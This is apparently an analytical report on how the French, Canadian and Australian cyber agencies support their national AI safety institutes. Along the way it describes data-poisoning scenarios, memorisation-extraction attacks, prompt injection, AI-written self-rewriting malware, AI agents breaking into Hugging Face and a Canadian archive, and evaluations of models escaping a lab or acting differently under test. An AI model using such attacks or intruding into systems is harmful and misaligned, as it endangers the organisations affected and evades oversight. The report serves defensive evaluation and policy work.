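ANSSI's guide leaves out ethics, privacy and personal data because they are outside the agency's expertise. It also does not cover data quality or model performance. LNE and Inria know a good deal about some of these subjects, which was perhaps the best argument for putting the agencies in one institute.

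### An exercise with a compromised supply chain

ANSSI ran a crisis exercise at Campus Cyber on 11 February 2025, eleven days after INESIA opened and on the last day of the AI Action Summit in Paris. About 200 professionals of some 20 nationalities took part, from more than 70 companies and other organisations, and another 50 people facilitated or observed. ANSSI thought AI and security specialists did not work together enough, so it mixed them in each crisis room.

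This was a discussion exercise, and nobody attacked a real system. The facilitators revealed the story in stages, and at each stage participants had to decide what their organisation would do. Two people led each room, one an expert in crisis management and the other in AI security.

ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) describes two scenarios. In the first, opportunistic criminals exploit a critical flaw in an open-source model made for office work, and data leaks through companies' AI assistants. In the second, a foreign state poisons the video surveillance data at an airport, which compromises a critical AI control system. Both attacks come through the supply chain, meaning the outside models, data and software an organisation uses to build its system.

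ANSSI considered the second kind of attack rather unlikely. *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), its press release from the following day, describes a similar attack, in which attackers poison a warehouse's cameras so that they ignore anyone wearing a certain colour. ANSSI called this particularly complex to carry out and said that conventional attacks, such as taking over an administrator's account, remained the most credible threat to AI systems. The airport scenario was still worth practising because, when an AI system misbehaves, investigators may be unable to find the cause and the operator may have to manage without the system for a long time.

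For this period, the participants suggested switching temporarily to another model or adjusting selected parameters, because retraining a model is expensive and slow. They also wanted written procedures for doing critical work by hand. An airport, for example, would need enough guards who know how to watch the screens themselves.

They also found that few people know about the flaws in AI models, and that public security alerts are often written for network administrators, while the people who have to act on them may be data scientists. The participants wanted alerts that both groups could use and more contact with AI researchers, who often see new weaknesses first.

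One suggestion was to record a model's written reasoning so that investigators can review it after an incident. This may help, but the reasoning can omit what produced the answer, so it is less reliable than a log of the files the model opened and the messages it sent.

ANSSI designed the exercise and published the materials in English so that any organisation could repeat it. The scenarios drew on a risk analysis that ANSSI led and that Inria, LNE and PEReN, among others, co-signed. The exercise is good evidence that ANSSI can organise people and understands how AI incidents unfold, but weak evidence of technical depth. ANSSI notes that the recommendations do not commit the participants or the organisers.

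### A tool for finding what a model remembers

ANSSI also helped to build PANAME, a free, open-source library for checking whether an AI model has retained personal data. CNIL, Inria, ANSSI and PEReN released the first version on 7 December 2026, the same day as INESIA's science day. Lausson (2026) recalls in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that people could once get ChatGPT to reveal data simply by making it repeat the word "poem".

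Audits of this kind generally use two types of attack. In an extraction attack, the tester tries to make the model reproduce text from its training data, as in the "poem" case. In a membership test, the tester already has a record, such as a patient's letter, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on than to similar new text. The tester therefore compares the model's probabilities for the letter with its probabilities for letters that cannot have been in the training data. One comparison proves little because some letters are more predictable than others, so the method needs many examples and careful statistics.

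A company needs to know whether its model has memorised people's details, because data protection law may apply if it has. ANSSI had declined to cover privacy in its 2024 guide. Working with CNIL, it could contribute its knowledge of attacks while CNIL dealt with the law. PANAME is better evidence of technical depth than any guide, although ANSSI's share of the work is uncertain because four bodies are behind the tool.

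The group that made PANAME also does not match INESIA's membership. CNIL, which helped make the tool, is not a member of the institute, and LNE did not take part even though it is a member. The French agencies evidently work together according to what each project needs.

### What attackers did with AI in 2025

*L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques*, a February 2026 assessment by ANSSI's incident response centre, CERT-FR, found that attackers were using generative AI at most stages of an attack. Operators linked to Iran reportedly researched their targets with Google's Gemini, and the North Korean group Lazarus created false companies and employees on social networks. Criminals paid a few dozen dollars for deepfake services to impersonate people. According to Ukraine's cyber defence service, Russian operators used AI to search large amounts of stolen data for anything of interest.

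Attackers also used AI to write malicious software. One program, Promptflux, has a function that prompts Gemini to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour, to make it harder for security software to recognise. ANSSI thought that only fairly capable developers could build such a program. Experienced groups used AI as one more generic tool, while beginners used it to learn and to get answers to technical questions.

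Most of these examples came from companies such as Google and Microsoft, and the assessment is mostly a careful compilation. ANSSI adds a little original evidence from incidents. In the clearest case, its investigators several times found websites that appeared to be AI-made, which attackers used to host malicious files or collect technical details about visitors.

ANSSI was equally careful about what it had not seen:

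- It knew of no cyber attack on a French organisation that used AI.
- It had identified no AI system that could carry out every stage of an attack by itself.
- It had received no report of anyone poisoning a generative model's training data.
- It found no confirmed case in which attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw that generative AI had discovered.

The first of these seems to conflict with the AI-made websites. Those sites may have been aimed at people elsewhere, or ANSSI may not have counted a fake website as an attack that used AI. Either way, a lack of sightings is poor evidence that such attacks aren't happening, because a phishing email looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. ANSSI acknowledged that attackers' progress is difficult to judge from what reaches their targets.

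ANSSI's view of AI flaw-finding soon went out of date. It had written that most available models were still too unstable and limited to find unknown flaws quickly and in large numbers. Within about two months, Anthropic announced Mythos, its flaw-finding model. In April, *IA & cybersécurité* (2026), a note from the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, described reactions to the model that ranged from panic to denial.

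The claim about autonomous attacks did not hold for much longer. By early August, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an incident connected with a model evaluation. CEA, the French atomic energy and research agency, tried to explain the incident to the public in *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Le scénario catastrophe d'une IA qui pirate un pays entier*, wrote that the question of whether an AI could conduct a cyber attack alone was no longer theoretical. In September, Marchive (2026), in *L'avènement de l'IA agentique dans le cycle d'attaque*, reported that autonomous attack tools were drastically reducing the time available for defence. The EU's cyber security agency said much the same in November, according to Euronews' *L'IA accélère les cyberattaques et réduit le temps de réponse,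 selon ENISA* (2026).

ANSSI's forecast proved more accurate than its description of the situation at the time. In the same February document, ANSSI considered it plausible that skilled attackers would automate an attack completely or almost completely in the short or medium term, and it called for regular reassessment.

The agency's director, Vincent Strubel, was still fairly calm about AI in October. Le Fil IA's *Comment les agents IA bouleversent la cybersécurité, défensive et offensive* (2026) quotes him as calling it a "force multiplier" that would not make impossible attacks possible. At the same event, the general who leads the Interior Ministry's cyber command said he was astonished by how fast AI had multiplied attacks. The two views are compatible because a faster attacker can exploit many more existing vulnerabilities without inventing new attacks. Strubel had told an Assemblée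 nationale inquiry that the basic problem was old, simple vulnerabilities everywhere.

On 1 December Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind several new cryptographic standards meant to resist quantum computers. Three days later ANSSI issued a technical opinion. Nobody can use the attack in the papers, because it would need more than 2^1000 quantum operations. For comparison, the universe contains an estimated 2^256 electrons. The attack is also far less efficient than the best known ones. But its approach is new, and ANSSI thinks that some cryptography now in use will probably become weaker, through quantum computers, AI, academic research or some combination. It advises combining old and new methods, so that an attacker has to break both.

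ANSSI responded quickly, in a field it knows well, but it largely endorsed the analysis of an outside group of cryptographers who had seen the papers about two weeks before publication. ANSSI published the opinion as its own, without using INESIA.

### Did the institute change ANSSI's work?

For most of its first two years, INESIA seems to have been a shared name for work its members would have done anyway. ANSSI wrote its guide before the institute existed and ran its exercise with Campus Cyber. ANSSI's own incident centre produced the threat assessment. Inria, LNE and PEReN were already working with ANSSI on the risk analysis behind the exercise, alongside CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency, which are not INESIA members.

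The shared name also had political uses. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government plan by the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle from the time of the launch, presents INESIA as a means of creating public trust in AI. According to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), France is far behind the United States and China in building models and is trying to gain influence through AI safety instead, with the institute as its showpiece. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* notes that France was also the first EU member state in the international network of AI institutes. Membership gave French experts a place among foreign evaluators while BSI was still working mainly with other cyber agencies.

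For the science day, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on evaluating AI in cyber security, which is the best evidence that the institute has made a difference. ANSSI's earlier AI publications explained how to protect a system or described what attackers were doing. For this report, it helped measure what the models themselves can do, which is an AI institute's central task. ANSSI says that INESIA's studies feed into advice on deploying AI agents and support the enforcement of the EU's AI Act.

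This does extend ANSSI's expertise, but three agencies could have written a joint report without an institute, and ANSSI does not say which of them ran which tests. The evidence so far suggests that INESIA has put ANSSI's knowledge of attacks to wider use only recently and mainly in one subject. A regular series of evaluations would be stronger evidence of the institute's value, especially if the results led ANSSI to change its own rules for generative AI.

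For 2027, INESIA plans to develop better evaluation methods, work more closely with its foreign counterparts on technical matters, and build "sovereign" French skills in adversarial methods, which are techniques for attacking AI models to test them. ANSSI is the obvious member to develop those skills, but it will need people who understand AI models as well as networks. Neither ANSSI nor INESIA has said how many such people it has.

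## What did Canada's CSE add to the country's AI institute?

CSE has no visible role in the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Canada launched this civilian institute on 12 November 2024, before France and long before Germany launched theirs. ANSSI, by contrast, has belonged to the French institute from the start, and BSI is one of the two agencies behind the German one. CSE is far larger than the Canadian institute and has a long record in machine learning, but the two seem to have worked mostly apart.

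### A small institute that works through others

The institute is an office inside the federal innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives its first budget as C$50 million over five years. That C$10 million a year has to cover research as well as salaries. If the institute spent all of it on staff at C$150,000 each, it could employ about 67 people. Its actual staff numbers do not seem to be public. By comparison, CSE has 4,178 employees and grew by 337 in the year to March 2026.

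Other organisations do much of the institute's research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) gives grants to academics, and the federal National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. CIFAR's programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, according to Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026).

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister, lists the projects begun with this money and the rest of the budget. CIFAR announced ten risky but promising projects in June 2025 and two longer ones in November. One of the longer projects deals with AI-generated material in the justice system, and the other with models that work badly for speakers of minority dialects. The government had begun 13 projects of its own, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots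 and the risks of autonomous agents. Few of these projects obviously require expertise in breaking into networks.

The institute's mandate also includes testing models. When it opened, the government was still deciding which risks to check for and whether to seek access to models before their release, an official told The Logic. It has since done much of its testing with other countries' institutes. For example, it contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to multilingual tests led by Singapore and the UK. It also signed a cooperation agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, and a C$1 million partnership with the UK institute to fund research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

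In July 2026, twenty months after its launch, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute published its first blog post, about what evaluators should disclose when they report a test. The subject is useful, but the delay suggests that the institute had told the public little directly. It does not appear to have published a frontier model evaluation that it ran alone.

The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched a national AI strategy on 4 June 2026 that promises to expand the institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* puts the investment at C$50 million, for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". It is unclear whether all of this is in addition to the first C$50 million.

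### Where CSE might have fitted in

At the launch, the government named cybersecurity as a research priority for the institute, gave that work to the National Research Council, and did not mention CSE. The minister's briefing a year later describes the institute's structure and partners in some detail but does not mention CSE either.

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) wrote its AI strategy after the institute had opened. In it, CSE aimed to engage the National Research Council, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and others who are learning to test the safety of AI models. CSE reported no joint project with the institute in the main account of its AI work for 2025–26. It did report a new partnership with the National Research Council to open a space in downtown Toronto for meeting researchers. The space is close to a centre for mathematics, and CSE presents it mainly as a way to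 reach academic mathematicians.

The institute has sensible reasons to keep some distance from CSE. It depends on university researchers, many of whom want to publish, and on foreign partners outside Canada's closest intelligence alliances. Some of them might hesitate to work with an agency that collects intelligence and runs offensive cyber operations. An AI developer could also worry that a weakness it disclosed for a safety test would be used for spying. Staff from the two bodies could still work together on selected tests, which would give the institute access to people who know what a real intrusion looks like.

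Canada's national AI strategy mostly separates the evaluation of AI models, which it assigns to the institute, from work with security agencies. In the strategy, the government pledges to work with law enforcement, security and intelligence agencies to test and deploy Canadian technology for cyber defence, fraud prevention and similar purposes. CSE would be an obvious partner for that work.

### A long record in machine learning

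The best public evidence of CSE's technical depth is UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), a mathematical method for turning complicated data into a picture that people can read. Leland McInnes and John Healy of CSE's research institute, the Tutte Institute for Mathematics and Computing, developed it with James Melville and released the code in 2018.

CSE first used UMAP on malicious software. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 suspicious programs and 500 measurements of each, which is too many to plot directly. UMAP links each program to those with the most similar measurements, with stronger links between more similar programs. It then arranges the programs as dots on a flat map, adjusting their positions until strongly linked programs are close together. Programs by the same author often share code, so they may form a visible clump, and the analyst can study a few of them instead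 of all of them.

The map preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances, so two clumps on opposite sides are not necessarily very different from each other. But the method works on almost any kind of data, and epidemiologists used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. By the time of its AI strategy, CSE counted more than 40 million downloads and over 13,000 studies that cite UMAP. The citations are better evidence of how widely UMAP is used, because automated systems often download the same library repeatedly.

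HDBSCAN, which people often use with UMAP, finds dense groups of points in data without needing the number of groups in advance, and it leaves out isolated points. Academic computer scientists published the method in 2013. CSE's McInnes and Healy later helped make it practical by writing a widely used Python version with Steve Astels, who worked at Shopify.

In 2025–26 the Tutte Institute published ten journal articles and a book and made 16 software releases, and people downloaded its libraries more than 6.5 million times a month. Neither BSI nor ANSSI has described any AI software of its own that is used nearly as widely. But UMAP is a data analysis tool, and a person can be an expert in it without knowing whether a language model will help someone build a weapon.

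CSE also builds AI for its own work. One of its tools tries to recognise malicious software that ordinary antivirus programs do not know, because foreign states often write new programs for use against government networks. The tool quarantines suspicious files. If the antivirus program later flags the same file, CSE learns that the tool was right and can use the case to improve it. Checking predictions this way takes little effort, but it works least well on the most important cases. If the antivirus program never flags a file, an analyst has to find out whether the tool raised a false alarm or caught malware that everyone else missed.

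CSE's other long-standing use of AI is translation. It has built its own translation models and says many of them match or outperform similar models from leading AI labs, though it gives no test results. It is now developing a tool that uses language models to translate from more than 200 languages into English and French and lets analysts ask questions about the material in ordinary sentences. CSE policy requires its linguists to check a translation before anyone relies on it for a decision or a report.

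Some of this research is closer to an AI institute's work. In 2025–26, CSE's researchers created test datasets to let CSE and its partners check how a model behaves before they use it in operations. CSE's strategy also calls for research on the vulnerabilities of AI systems and how to exploit them, a natural interest for an agency that both defends and attacks networks. CSE has not published the test data or any results, so outsiders cannot judge this work.

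CSE also co-funds some open research at universities, including work on safe and secure AI, through a programme with Canada's science and engineering research council. The programme will support four research communities. The second, which CSE announced in its latest annual report, is led by McGill University and brings together researchers from ten universities to analyse large collections of text, code and images. The universities do the research, though the grants indicate which topics interest CSE.

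### The Frontier AI Lab's first pilot

CSE's Cyber Centre has a Frontier AI Lab, which studies what the newest models can do for network defenders and brings in people from government, universities and industry. CSE's AI strategy had described language models as not designed to reason and as having "no concept of numeracy", but by the summer of 2026 the lab's staff were using them to plan attacks on test computers and to write software.

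The lab described its first project, which concerned detection rules, in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *An introduction to the Communications Security Establishment Canada's work on artificial intelligence* in August 2026. A detection rule describes suspicious activity, which monitoring software looks for in records of what is happening on a network's computers. For example, a program that only transfers files has little reason to open a command shell, which lets someone give the computer commands. If it does, an intruder may have taken control of the program, so the rule triggers an alarm.

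If a rule is too narrow, attackers can avoid it with a small change, and if it is too broad, it produces more false alarms than analysts can handle. The lab therefore had one Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, write the rules and another, the flaw-finding model Mythos, try to get past them.

The work went through these steps:

1. Opus 4.8 read public research about a threat and proposed patterns that might reveal an attack.
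2. Mythos planned attacks that the rules ought to catch. It could use demonstrations that other researchers had published or, where there were none, try to write its own.
3. Software set up virtual computers in a lab, with the same monitoring tools that the Cyber Centre uses on real networks.
4. Mythos ran several versions of each attack in the lab, and the system checked which ones the rules had caught.
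5. The models revised the rules and repeated the tests, and they also ran the rules on real records to look for false alarms.
6. Opus 4.8 put the finished rules into the required formats and sent them to analysts with the evidence.

The system gave Mythos each rule's logic and a list of its known blind spots. A real attacker would seldom have this information, so the test was harder on the rules than many real attacks would be.

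A person had to approve each attack in the lab before any commands ran on the target machines, a useful precaution given the UK institute's incident with unwatched agents in July. At the end, analysts had to review each rule before it was added to the Cyber Centre's collection, and they could accept, change or reject it. Analysts can also adjust the instructions that the models follow at each stage.

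The lab tested the system on a public collection of software flaws with nine working demonstrations. The Cyber Centre reports that the system finished in under an hour, while the same stages usually take several hours to a week. The lab tested more than five variants of each technique and got eight new production rules from the exercise.

The most informative results are for a rule about hijacked programs that make secure connections to other computers. The Cyber Centre lists five versions of the attack and shows how the original and revised rules handled each.

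| Version of the attack | What the hijacked program does | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Opens a command shell in the usual way | Caught | Caught |
| Cosmetic | Much the same, with a changed name | Missed | Caught |
| Structural, known program | Starts a familiar program directly | Caught | Caught |
| Structural, new program | Starts a program the rule has not seen before | Missed | Caught |
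| Behavioural | Does everything itself and starts no other program | Missed | Caught |

The original rule missed three of the five attacks. It failed when a name was changed, which is about the easiest change an attacker can make. The behavioural version was harder to detect because the rule looked for one program starting another, which never happened in this version, so the models had to find a different sign in the network records. They added three new signals to the rule, and the revised rule caught every attack on the list. An attacker could still escape the last signal by hiding the stolen program's instructions inside the secure connection it already had.

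This counts as original technical work because the Cyber Centre's own staff ran the models and published the misses and the remaining gap along with the successes. BSI's guide to evasion attacks has no such measurements.

### How much the pilot proves

The score of five out of five is weak evidence that the rule improved, because the models revised it until it caught these particular attacks, which made a good result almost certain. The lab would have to test the rule on new variants that weren't used in the revision. Preferably, people or another company's model would write them, since both models came from Anthropic and may miss the same kinds of attack.

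The time saved is also uncertain. The Cyber Centre did not give the same nine demonstrations to human analysts, so nobody knows whether the job would have taken them three hours or five days. It is unclear whether the hour includes the time people spent approving attacks and reviewing the finished rules. Carefully checking eight unfamiliar rules could easily take an analyst longer than the models took to write them.

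False alarms matter at least as much as speed. The lab reports that it ran a version of the rule with five signals on three days of real records and found no false alarms. This is encouraging, but three days can miss a weekly backup or a monthly maintenance job. The test also did not cover the sixth signal, which caught the behavioural attack. A legitimate program may well open several network connections, so that signal would need its own careful check.

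The Cyber Centre does not report an error rate over many cases, how many draft rules the analysts rejected, or how the eight rules performed after the lab handed them over. The sample rule it published, dated 13 July 2026, was still marked "testing". The Canadian AI Safety Institute had given its advice on reporting evaluations five days earlier. The rule-writing work would have been a good project for the two bodies to write up together.

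The system may be open to prompt injection, since an attacker could publish a convincing threat report with hidden instructions for the model. It would be an attractive target because it can search records from real government networks. CSE lists prompt injection among the threats in its AI strategy. The human approvals would stop some attempts, but the Cyber Centre does not explain what other protection the system has.

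The Cyber Centre says that parts of the system are already useful in daily operations, and it is using the same methods to turn confirmed false alarms into improvements to older rules. Making one model attack another model's work is a good idea, and it is reasonable for a first article about a new tool to describe only one example. The evidence supports the modest claim that frontier models can draft and improve detection rules quickly under supervision, but it does not yet show how much better protected Canada's networks are.

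The article was supposed to be the first in a series on the lab's findings, including the limits of frontier AI, but no second article seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published other material on AI in the meantime, such as its October *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) on how AI agents speed up attacks, but there is no sign that this bulletin came from the lab's experiments.

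### Using a model and testing a model

The lab used Mythos as a tool for testing rules and did not set out to test the model itself. The two kinds of work are easy to confuse because both involve a powerful model, a closed lab and simulated attacks.

The Cyber Centre reported no tests of the kind that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would run to find out how dangerous Mythos was. The institute would run each test many times on targets of known difficulty and compare the success rate with those of other models and of skilled people. It might also check whether the model refused harmful requests, tried to leave the lab or behaved differently when it appeared to detect a test.

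The pilot's results don't show why Mythos failed to get past the revised rule. The rule may have been strong, or Mythos may have missed a way around it. The rule is better for a defender either way, but an evaluator would need to know which explanation is right. The pilot does show that Mythos could plan attacks, run them and find ways around a rule, but this is an observation from one project, with no success rate.

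CSE's public record is mainly about using AI for defence and intelligence, and advising others on how to use it safely. The advice includes a primer of ten security measures for AI, published in March 2026, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence*, which treats the newest models as both a risk to computer systems and a tool for protecting them. In June, the Centre (2026) urged Canadian organisations to act on these risks, following a joint statement by the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Canada and four other English-speaking countries.

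CSE's preference for defence is understandable, because the threat of attack has become more urgent. In the autumn Transluce, an AI research company, identified attempts by AI agents to break into Library and Archives Canada. CSE found "no indication" that the agents had got into government systems (Nichols, 2026, *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*). In November the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) warned that attackers were using such tools to find and attack internet-connected systems.

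At the start of December, the government disclosed unauthorised activity on its own networks by hackers who appeared to be using AI. The Straits Times reported that some public web pages might have to go offline during repairs (*Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline*, 2026). A day later, CSE's chief, Scott Jones, told Canadians there was no reason to panic (CP24, *'We are not doomed'*, 2026). No public information connects the lab's new rules with the discovery of this intrusion, so it is not evidence for or against the pilot.

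The Library and Archives case also shows why a defender might need an AI institute. CSE can check whether an intruder got in, but somebody has to study how an AI agent behaves to find out why it tried to get in and whether its developer or user wanted it to. In this case, an outside research company helped to identify the agents.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute renewed its cooperation with the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026 to get more help with evaluation. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) provides for more sharing of information about frontier models and good testing methods, and for the two institutes to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. This is a sensible choice, since the UK institute has far more experience of testing models than CSE has shown in public. But the Frontier AI Lab, which is part of the same government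 as the Canadian institute, already has staff who run Mythos against realistic networks, and lending a few of them to the institute would be an inexpensive first step.

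## What did the Australian Signals Directorate do before and after Australia opened its AI institute?

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) had been publishing advice on AI security for two years, most of it jointly with other agencies, when the government announced an AI institute on 25 November 2025. In November 2023 ASD signed guidelines on secure AI development that British and American agencies had drafted. In January 2024 it led a short introduction to threats such as data poisoning and prompt injection, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, which agencies in several other countries co-signed. In 2025 it joined American agencies in publishing advice on protecting the data that AI systems rely on. These publications explained known threats and precautions and reported no new experiments.

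ASD began a series of public notices on frontier models before the institute started work in mid-2026, so for a few months ASD was the government's main source of technical advice about them.

### A new branch of the industry department

Ministers Ayres and Charlton promised in their announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, that the institute would be able to make sure AI companies obey Australian law. Papers the government later released under freedom of information law describe a more modest body. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), the institute is a branch of the department's technology policy division. It has no statutory powers, enforces nothing and does not advise the public. The National AI Centre, another government body, passes the institute's findings on to businesses.

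The department planned four teams. One would look for new risks and harms, and another would test advanced models. A third would advise agencies and regulators and deal with the intelligence community. The fourth would handle requests from regulators and track how they respond to each risk. Only the testing team clearly needs people who can examine a model themselves.

Industry minister Ayres gave the institute's budget as A$29.9 million when he launched the national AI plan in December 2025. His department's papers list A$29.8 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, and then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The A$0.1 million difference between the two totals is probably due to rounding. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, compares this budget with the roughly A$460 million that Britain allocated to its institute in a single spending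 review. She reports that speakers at a national AI safety forum in July strongly supported a much larger budget.

The exact opening date is unclear, but the institute appears to have opened in June or early July 2026. Ayres had promised a start in early 2026, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected to be able to test frontier models in-house by 30 April. In May, when Australia signed a cooperation agreement with the UK institute, the department still described the Australian institute as "currently being established". In mid-July, the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, said in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney, that the institute was running and had begun testing frontier models in its first month.

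Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, runs the institute. Paul Salmon was due to join in July to lead its research on safety science, and other staff have worked at the UK institute and Google DeepMind. The total number of staff does not seem to be public.

The AI institute's first projects are mostly collaborations. It and the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, are studying what happens when many AI agents interact, including how a malicious instruction given to one agent can spread to the rest. CSIRO, the national science agency, leads a project on how people can supervise very capable AI systems, with support from the AI institute and British partners. Charlton expected results later in 2026. He did not name the frontier models that the AI institute was testing or describe any findings, and the institute does not appear to have published an evaluation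 of its own by early December.

### A partnership with no public agreement

Australia's AI Safety Institute names ASD and CSIRO as technical partners but does not explain what ASD does for it. The institute has written agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts and with AI developers, including Anthropic. Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation* reports that Anthropic agreed to share what it learns about its models' capabilities and to take part in joint safety evaluations. No comparable agreement between the institute and ASD seems to be public.

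The planning papers also contain little sign of ASD. Under "consultation", they list only parts of the department that wrote them, although officials blacked out other passages before release. ASD may have been involved in ways the government prefers not to disclose. Charlton's "technical partners" for model testing may well include ASD.

In its series on frontier models, ASD repeatedly cited the British institute's test results but did not mention the Australian institute. The omission was unavoidable in April, when there was nothing to cite, but by August the Australian institute was open and testing models.

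### The series on frontier models

Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds software flaws, on 7 April 2026. Two days later, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded by warning that AI was steadily reducing the money and skill needed to find and exploit such flaws. ASD had not tested Mythos and based its warning on Anthropic's description of the model, a December 2025 warning from OpenAI, and a blog post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

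In the notice, ASD advised organisations to patch every day and to consider installing all updates, however minor the flaws they fix. Organisations usually rate updates by the severity of those flaws, test them, and install the urgent ones first. But an attacker can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and the people who assign the ratings may not keep up once AI finds flaws in large numbers.

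On 30 April ASD published an update on what such models could and could not do. (ASD's news page lists it under 8 May.) This time the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had better evidence, though again it all came from other people:

- The UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos was not dramatically better than earlier models at individual tasks but was the first to link them into a complete intrusion by itself. On some runs it finished a simulated attack on a company network that took 32 steps.
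- The same testers found that the model kept improving when they gave it more computing power, with no limit in sight.
- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, credited Mythos with finding 271 of the flaws it had repaired in one release.
- Outside researchers had reproduced many of the model's flaw-finding methods with cheap models that anyone can download.

Based on the last finding, ASD warned that defenders could no longer safely assume that attackers would be many months behind the best models.

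Another of ASD's conclusions went further than the evidence. ASD reported that the British test networks had no active defenders, no alerts and no software to detect intruders, and that Mythos often got stuck when the testers divided a network into separate zones. From this it inferred that existing defences, properly installed, still slow down attacks that use AI. The results support that inference for dividing a network, but not for alerts or human defenders, because the tests left those out. ASD may still be right, but finding out would require running Mythos against a defended network, which a signals intelligence agency is well placed to do.

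ASD published two more guides in the next ten weeks. In May the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) explained how security teams could use AI themselves, and warned that an AI tool with too much access can give attackers a new way in. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), published on 6 July, lists actions for government bodies, large companies and operators of critical infrastructure, arranged by how soon to take them. ASD cites no tests or other evidence for the list.

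The July list acknowledges that installing updates quickly will sometimes break a service because nobody has had time to test them properly, a drawback that security advice often ignores. ASD therefore wants boards to formally accept short outages of websites and other online services in return for faster fixes. It also wants them to tolerate less risk from old online systems that their makers no longer fix. A technician who takes a payment page offline at noon to install an urgent update can then point to the board's decision. The list also includes familiar advice, such as checking every day which services are reachable from the internet and removing the unnecessary ones.

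A week later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) argued that a good harness can matter as much as the model inside it. A harness is the software around one or more models that plans their work, lets them use tools and checks their results. The detection-rule system that Canada's CSE built is one example. With a good harness, a mid-range model can do about as well as a top model, so an organisation can defend itself without access to the best models.

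ASD's evidence came from public benchmarks, such as CyberGym, and from recent products. One product was Microsoft's harness, which coordinates more than 100 specialised agents. ASD noted that Microsoft's June updates repaired 206 flaws, a record for the company, but did not say how many the harness had found. The other examples came from Anthropic, Cisco, OpenAI and the security firm Hadrian.

ASD thanked Anthropic, Cisco, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Commonwealth Bank for their advice on the update, which describes harnesses made by four of the five. Consulting those four was sensible because they know the products best, but they would all benefit if organisations followed ASD's recommendation to adopt such tools. ASD could have tested two or three harnesses on the same software and published how many real flaws and false alarms each produced. The practical guides it promised instead would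 be a good place for this comparison.

The board guidance of 5 August, which ASD wrote with the Australian Institute of Company Directors, is the least technical of the series. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gives directors questions to put to their managers, for example whether the company could still detect an attack that took hours instead of days. It also asks them to consider their dependence on AI suppliers under foreign ownership or influence. Almost any Australian company that uses a frontier model depends on such suppliers. The guidance reports no tests and cites no studies.

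ASD reported no test of its own in any of these publications, and it has published nothing like CSE's experiment with detection rules. Its staff may have tested Mythos in secret, but its published work relies on other people's results, which it has read quickly and mostly carefully.

### How advice becomes a requirement

Most organisations can ignore ASD's notices, but government agencies and their suppliers have less choice about the *Information Security Manual*, a large catalogue of security controls that ASD usually revises every quarter. ASD added four controls on AI in June 2026, according to Cybernion's *ISM June 2026 Changes* (2026). Cybernion sells security assessments, so it has a commercial reason to stress the importance of the changes, but the report's author is an ASD-endorsed assessor.

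The table applies the controls to an imaginary assistant that summarises a department's classified files.

| Control | What it demands | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ISM-2112 | An AI application that processes classified data cannot directly reach public data sources outside | It cannot search the web |
| ISM-2113 | The application flags actions that the organisation has defined as risky, and a person approves them first | It asks an official before it emails a summary to another department |
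| ISM-2114 | The organisation records how the application normally behaves and watches for departures from this | Staff notice if it suddenly opens hundreds of unrelated files |
| ISM-2116 | Suitable AI models help to detect security events and incidents | None directly; the security team uses AI to search its records |

The first control removes one route for prompt injection, because the assistant never reads a stranger's web page. Hidden instructions can still arrive in a document sent to the department. The second control depends heavily on how the organisation defines a risky action. If a department lists only file deletion as risky, the assistant can email summaries without asking anyone. ASD could have named a few actions that always need approval, though a list that suits both a tax office and a hospital would have been hard to find.

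The manual's authority comes from other parts of government. The Department of Home Affairs runs the Protective Security Policy Framework, which sets security rules for federal agencies. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports that the department issued an advisory instructing agencies to prioritise complying with the manual and telling them they do not need access to frontier models. An independent assessor compares a system with the manual's controls, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risks and authorise the system. ASD writes the controls and endorses the assessors, but does not issue fines.

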